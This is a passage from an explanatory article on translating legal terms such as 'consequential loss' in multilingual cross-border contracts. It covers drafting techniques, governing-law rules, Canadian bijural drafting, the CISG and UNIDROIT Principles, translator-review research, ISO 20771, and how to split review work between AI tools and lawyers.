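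Reading a few extra clauses is also unreliable. In the invented contract, four of the 346 unflagged clauses contain a mismatch. If the lawyer read 50 of the 346 at random, the chance of finding at least one mismatch would be about 47%.

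## Drafting and expert review

The French reader misunderstood the building contract because of one verb, "indemnify". Translating it as *indemniser* would have done little harm if the clause had said that the contractor must repay the employer even when the contractor has kept all its promises. Drafters can often make a document less dependent on legal labels by spelling out obligations like this. This advice rests mostly on practitioners' experience, whereas the case for specialist review has some experimental support.

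### Writing the result instead of the label

"Consequential loss" has no settled meaning in Belgium either, and CMS advises parties to avoid it in contracts under Belgian law. It suggests either using recognised concepts such as direct and indirect damage, or listing every loss the clause covers. The first option may suit a contract that only Belgian lawyers will read. In a cross-border contract, it leaves the clause ambiguous, because "indirect loss" has almost opposite effects in England and France.

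A list can also be ambiguous. One of CMS's sample clauses excludes "indirect, incidental, or consequential damages, including but not limited to" lost production and lost profits. A court could treat the listed items only as examples of indirect damage, and the buyer could still claim profits it lost directly.

Suppose the seller and buyer of the defective machine want the result that the traditional English reading would give. The seller pays 100,000 euros for repairs and 400,000 for ordinary lost profit, but not the 500,000 lost on the exceptional contract. They could replace "The seller is not liable for consequential loss" with this:

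1. If the machine is defective, the seller shall pay (a) the reasonable cost of repairing it and (b) the profit that the buyer loses while it stands still, except profit on the contract described in Schedule 2.
2. The seller shall not pay for any other loss that the defect causes, whether direct or indirect, and whether or not the seller could foresee it.
3. These limits do not apply to intent, gross negligence or injury to a person.
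4. English law governs this contract. The United Nations sales convention does not apply.
5. The English text prevails. The German text is for information only.

| Change | Ambiguity it removes |
|---|---|
| A list of the losses the seller pays for | Whether ordinary lost profit is "consequential" |
| A schedule that identifies the exceptional contract | Which profit is exceptional |
| "Whether direct or indirect" | Whether the exclusion covers only indirect loss |
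| An exception for serious fault and injury | Whether the parties meant to exclude these too |
| A governing-law clause | Which country's law fills the gaps |
| A prevailing-language clause | Which text decides if the two differ |

The new clause is longer, but translators no longer need an equivalent for "consequential loss". It still contains some legal terms, such as "gross negligence", which English law defines less firmly than German law does.

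### Mandatory rules that remain

Clear wording alone can't make an exclusion clause valid. In England, the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 requires many exclusions to be reasonable, although it exempts many international sales. If French law governed the contract, the rule on hidden defects could still bar a professional seller from relying on the clause.

Under German law, the main obstacle is the control of standard terms. These rules are likely to apply if a seller puts the new clause into its template, because they cover terms that a party prepares for more than two contracts, according to Taylor Wessing's *Frequently asked question* (2018). The clause makes an exception for gross negligence but still limits liability for breach of essential duties, so a court would probably strike it out and award the buyer the full million. Ostendorf (2025), in *Auslegung und Wirksamkeit von Freizeichnungsklauseln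 im unternehmerischen Geschäftsverkehr*, considers it virtually impossible to draft an enforceable limit on liability under German law and finds far more leeway in English and Swiss law.

Changing only the governing law of a standard form contract can be costly. ITIC's *Beware changes to contracts in German jurisdiction* (2017) warns German companies about a ship management contract published by the shipping association BIMCO and based on common law principles. If the parties replace English law with German law because both are in Germany, the manager may lose its limit on liability entirely.

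Choosing English law doesn't always avoid the German rules. Under Article 3(3) of the Rome I Regulation, which sets the EU's rules on the governing law of contracts, a country's mandatory rules still apply if everything about the contract except the choice of law is connected with that country. If two companies in Bavaria choose English law in a contract for a machine that never leaves Germany, a German court will still apply Germany's mandatory rules.

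### Keeping the original term beside its translation

Some legal terms are too useful to replace with a description. Several company purchase agreements collected in Law Insider's *Common use of German Terms Clause in Contracts* put a German term in parentheses after the English one and give the German term precedence. In these agreements, "possession (*Besitz*)" means *Besitz*, regardless of what an English lawyer understands by "possession".

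One version of the clause uses only the German term *Besitz*, while another specifies its meaning under the law of the Federal Republic of Germany. The second is safer because *Besitz* means something else in Austria. It also gives an AI reviewer an explicit instruction about which law to apply, though the reviewer could still miss the instruction if it receives the clause without the definitions section.

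A drafter can also name the provision that defines the term. Business Law Today's *Common-Law Drafting in Civil-Law Jurisdictions* recommends this for "without culpable delay", but cites section 121 of the German Commercial Code instead of section 121 of the Civil Code, which contains the definition. The advice is good, but the error is a reason to have a German lawyer check the reference before anyone signs.

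### Governing law and prevailing language

Contracts in more than one language need a prevailing-language clause to establish which wording counts and a governing-law clause to establish what that wording means in law. According to the advisory firm PwC, if English law governs a contract, a German court has to give its legal terms their meaning under English law and, where necessary, consult an expert on that law.

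National laws can limit which language parties use in a contract. *The Languages of Contract* (Brutti, 2022) explains that France requires French in consumer contracts but generally lets two businesses choose another language. EU law restricts such requirements. The EU Court of Justice rejected a Flemish rule that voided cross-border employment contracts not written in Dutch.

The judge may also have to work from a translation, even if the English text prevails. Brutti cites a 2001 decision of France's highest civil court that requires a French translation before a court examines a foreign-language document. A translator who had no part in the negotiations may then have to find a French term for "consequential loss" after all. Parties can sometimes avoid this by choosing a court that works in English. Herbert's *Die Einführung von Englisch als Gerichtssprache* (2026) describes commercial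 courts in Germany, France, the Netherlands and Switzerland that allow English fully or in part. Herbert supports these courts but accepts that proceedings in English may lose precision.

### English terms in a contract under German law

*Introduction to Part 3* (Cordero-Moss, 2011) observes that nearly all international commercial contracts follow common law models, which drafters adapt only slightly to the governing law. If the parties have not expressly chosen a law, a court can sometimes infer a choice from their obvious reliance on one legal system, according to *Common law-based contracts under German law* (Dannemann, 2011). A contract that expressly chooses German law but is full of English terms is a harder case.

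The German decisions of 1991 and 1993 favoured the common law meaning, on the assumption that people who use a technical term want its technical meaning. This approach also lets a company use the same clause in several countries and expect the same result.

However, the parties may have written in English only because it was the language they shared. An Italian supplier and a Korean buyer who choose German law may never have heard of *Hadley v Baxendale*, and their choice of law suggests that they wanted German rules. There is also no single common law meaning to adopt, since Australian courts read "consequential loss" differently from English ones.

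Some English terms also depend on rules that German law doesn't have. Triebel (2009), in *Pitfalls of English as a Contract Language*, gives the example of *force majeure*, a clause that excuses a party when events outside its control prevent performance. A party needs this excuse in England, where liability for breach generally doesn't depend on fault. German law normally requires fault for damages, so Triebel considers the clause meaningless there, and possibly harmful because it can distort the fault rule. He goes too far in calling its effects in England "well settled", because they depend on the wording of each clause.

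Adopting the English meaning of a term also leaves open how a court should interpret the rest of the sentence. Triebel points out that English law has a general rule for reading ambiguous words against the party that chose them, while German law applies such a rule only to standard terms. A court could therefore use an English definition and still reach a result that an English lawyer would not expect.

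The dispute extends beyond Germany. Sharei (2025), in *Rechtsbegriffe in internationalen Wirtschaftsverträgen*, compares how different countries treat legal terms in international contracts and thinks some approaches rest on serious misunderstandings. Adams, in *When Common-Law Contract Terminology Collides with Civil Law*, reports a Spanish lawyer's remark that civil law courts essentially ignore "consequential damages". This is one person's impression, and the German decisions don't support it as a general statement.

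The best starting point seems to be what the parties actually understood, which German law puts before the literal wording. The common law meaning is a reasonable inference if English lawyers negotiated the clause for both sides, but a weak one if someone copied the clause from a template. A drafter can avoid the question by stating the intended result or specifying which jurisdiction's meaning applies.

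### Canadian drafting for four groups of readers

Canada's federal laws apply both in Québec, which has civil law, and in the common law provinces. Parliament enacts them in English and French, so each version has to work for both civil law and common law readers. Since 1978, federal bills have been drafted by pairs of jurists, one English-speaking and usually trained in common law, the other French-speaking and most often trained in civil law. Justice Canada's *Some thoughts on bijuralism in Canada and the world* reports complaints that, even with this pairing, the French versions relied too heavily on civil law and the English ones on common law.

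Justice Canada's *Bijuralism in Canada* describes four techniques that drafters now use:

| Technique | Method | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Common term | One word serves both systems | "loan" and *prêt* |
| Definition | The statute lists what the term covers in each system | "secured creditor" includes the holder of a mortgage or a hypothec |
| Simple double | The terms of both systems stand side by side | "real property or immovable" |
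| Paragraphed double | Each system has its own paragraph | "liability" means extracontractual civil liability in Québec and liability in tort elsewhere |

One federal statute used "special damages" in English and *dommages-intérêts spéciaux* in French. The two terms matched, so a translation metric would have detected no error. But both named a common law concept, so neither worked properly in Québec's civil law system. The revised English text uses "pre-trial pecuniary loss" for Québec and "special damages" for the other provinces, and the French text makes the same distinction.

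The method needs continual maintenance. Québec's new Civil Code of 1994 abolished the *privilège*, a kind of priority for certain creditors, and replaced some terms that federal statutes used. According to Justice Canada's *Bijuralism and Harmonization*, Parliament has passed three acts to bring federal law into line with Québec civil law.

Naming both the common law and civil law concepts suits legislation better than contracts. One paragraph of a statute can apply in Québec and another in Ontario, but a contract normally has one governing law. If a contract under Ontario law granted a "mortgage or hypothec", a court might have to decide whether the second word added anything. Even in a statute, naming both concepts doesn't give them the same effects. The definition of "secured creditor" covers both kinds of lender, but each lender's rights against the property still come largely from provincial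 law.

### Neutral terms in the CISG and the UNIDROIT Principles

The United Nations Convention on Contracts for the International Sale of Goods (CISG) replaces many national rules on cross-border sales between businesses. Its drafters mostly avoided terms tied to one legal system. Article 79 refers to an "impediment" beyond a party's control, not to *force majeure*. Article 74 allows damages for loss, including lost profit, without dividing it into direct and consequential loss. Damages are limited to what the party in breach could have foreseen as a possible result. Article 7 requires courts to consider the convention's international character when they interpret it.

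A neutral term can still resemble one from national law. A buyer who "avoids" a contract under the CISG ends it because of a serious breach, while English lawyers normally use "avoid" for undoing a contract that was defective from the start, for example because of a misrepresentation. The CISG's French text uses *résolution*, which is closer to French lawyers' own word for ending a contract after a breach.

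The convention also can't give a neutral meaning to terms that the parties add. If they exclude "consequential loss", article 8 gives the words the meaning a party intended, if the other party knew or should have known that intention, and otherwise the meaning a reasonable person in the other party's position would have given them. Under article 4, national law still governs whether the exclusion is valid and who owns the goods.

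The UNIDROIT Principles, published by an intergovernmental institute in Rome, cover commercial contracts in general, but they are not a treaty and normally apply only if the parties choose them. They use the term "agreed payment for non-performance" instead of "liquidated damages" or "penalty", and they allow a court to reduce a grossly excessive sum. If a contract has two equally authoritative language versions that differ, article 4.7 gives preference to the one drafted first.

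Mandatory national rules still apply under article 1.4 of the UNIDROIT Principles (2004), and one of the Principles' model clauses leaves a space for the national law that will fill any gaps. If French law governs, a judge can therefore raise a derisory agreed sum, even though the Principles provide only for reductions. Translators also haven't adopted the neutral vocabulary consistently. Duan and Sun compared an English translation of the contract rules in China's Civil Code with the Principles and found inconsistencies over pairs such as "obligor" and "debtor".

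### Evidence on who finds legal errors

Drafting can't help once the parties have signed a document, so someone has to review its translation. Prieto Ramos and Guzmán (2024), in *The impact of specialised translator training and professional experience on legal translation*, tested which translators do this well. They asked 44 translators working for international organisations to revise a 494-word Spanish translation of a report from a small common law country. The translation contained 12 errors, nine of them legal. One error was translating "magistrate" as *magistrado*, which in Spain means a senior rank of judge.

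The table shows the average results for participants with at least three years' experience in legal translation. The remaining errors include any that the participants introduced.

| Background | People | Legal errors missed, out of 9 | All errors left | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation degree with legal specialisation | 10 | 1.8 | 3.7 | 82 |
| Law degree | 10 | 2.2 | 4.7 | 100 |
| Translation degree without legal specialisation | 5 | 2.6 | 5.0 | 72 |
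| Other degree | 5 | 4.2 | 7.0 | 83 |

Even the best participant missed one error. With groups this small, the difference between the first two rows could be due to chance, but the difference between the first and last is hard to explain that way. Almost everyone in the group without legal or translation training overlooked *magistrado*, and one of them wrote that the text had "barely any substantial errors".

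Legal training also carried a risk, as the ten experienced law graduates introduced six of the 11 new legal errors. One graduate changed a literal Spanish translation of "Civil Procedure Rules" to *Normas de Enjuiciamiento*, which echoes the title of Spain's own procedural code. Prieto Ramos and Guzmán attribute such changes to the reviser's knowledge of the home legal system. Chatbots make much the same mistake when they default to one jurisdiction.

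In one experiment, about two thirds of participants thought a machine could have produced a translation that was written by a human. A client therefore needs to tell the reviewer where a draft came from. The experiment supports specialised training for revisers, but it did not test contracts or lawyers qualified in the source country's law. The common practice of asking one lawyer from each jurisdiction to review a draft rests on professional custom and the plausible reason that each knows a different law.

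### What ISO 20771 requires

ISO's international standard *Legal translation* (2020) sets requirements for individual translators. It separates the translator from the reviser, who compares the translation with the original, and from the reviewer, who checks whether the translation suits its purpose. The process also includes agreeing on a specification, final verification and keeping records.

Prieto Ramos and Guzmán criticise the standard's qualification rules, saying that no empirical data support them. A law graduate needs three years' experience in legal translation. A translation graduate needs either the same experience and a postgraduate law degree, or five years' experience. A graduate in any other field also needs five years. The standard gives no extra credit for a specialised degree in legal translation, although people with that training did best in the test. The participants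 with other degrees had at least three years' experience, but not necessarily five, so their poor results are only indirect evidence against the five-year rule.

ISO 20771 doesn't cover machine translation output, even if a translator corrects it. A translator may consult a machine translation and still comply. But if an agency has a model translate a whole contract and then has a translator correct it, the agency can't present the result as a translation under the standard. The standard is under review, so these rules may change.

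### Dividing the work between AI and experts

Professional rules on AI make the lawyer responsible for the result. In *Ayinde v Haringey* (2025), the Divisional Court in London held that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources. Under the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024), the amount of checking depends on the tool and the task. Neither sets out how to divide work on a translated contract between AI systems and reviewers, so the division below is a judgement based on the kinds of error each makes.

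| Task | AI's part | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Finding inconsistent terms, changed numbers and missing clauses | Most of the work | Translator, with a light review |
| Translating a contract so that a manager can see what it is about | First draft | Translator, with a light review and a warning not to rely on it |
| Explaining what a clause does in the original | Collecting statutes and cases | Source-law lawyer |
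| Predicting how a foreign reader will understand the translation | Suggesting possible misreadings | Target-law lawyer |
| Choosing the final wording of the translation | Suggesting alternatives | Translator, after hearing both lawyers |
| Deciding whether an exclusion, indemnity or agreed sum is valid | Finding relevant provisions | Lawyer qualified in the governing law |
| Moving a contract to a new governing law | Listing terms that may change their effect | Lawyer qualified in the new law |

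For the machine contract, the English lawyer would explain that the buyer can probably claim ordinary lost profit. The German lawyer would warn that a reader in Munich may think *mittelbarer Schaden* includes such profit. Neither should choose the final German wording alone, because the English lawyer may not know how it reads in Germany and the German lawyer may adapt it to German law. The translator can then keep "consequential loss" in the German text and add a short explanation, which both lawyers check.

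This is too expensive for many contracts. If a company can afford only one lawyer, it should usually choose one qualified in the governing law, who can say what the clause does and whether it is valid. The translator can mark the doubtful terms and ask the lawyer specific questions, such as "Does this exclusion cover ordinary lost profit?" A lawyer asked only to confirm that the translation is accurate could truthfully say yes without resolving the mismatch between the legal concepts.
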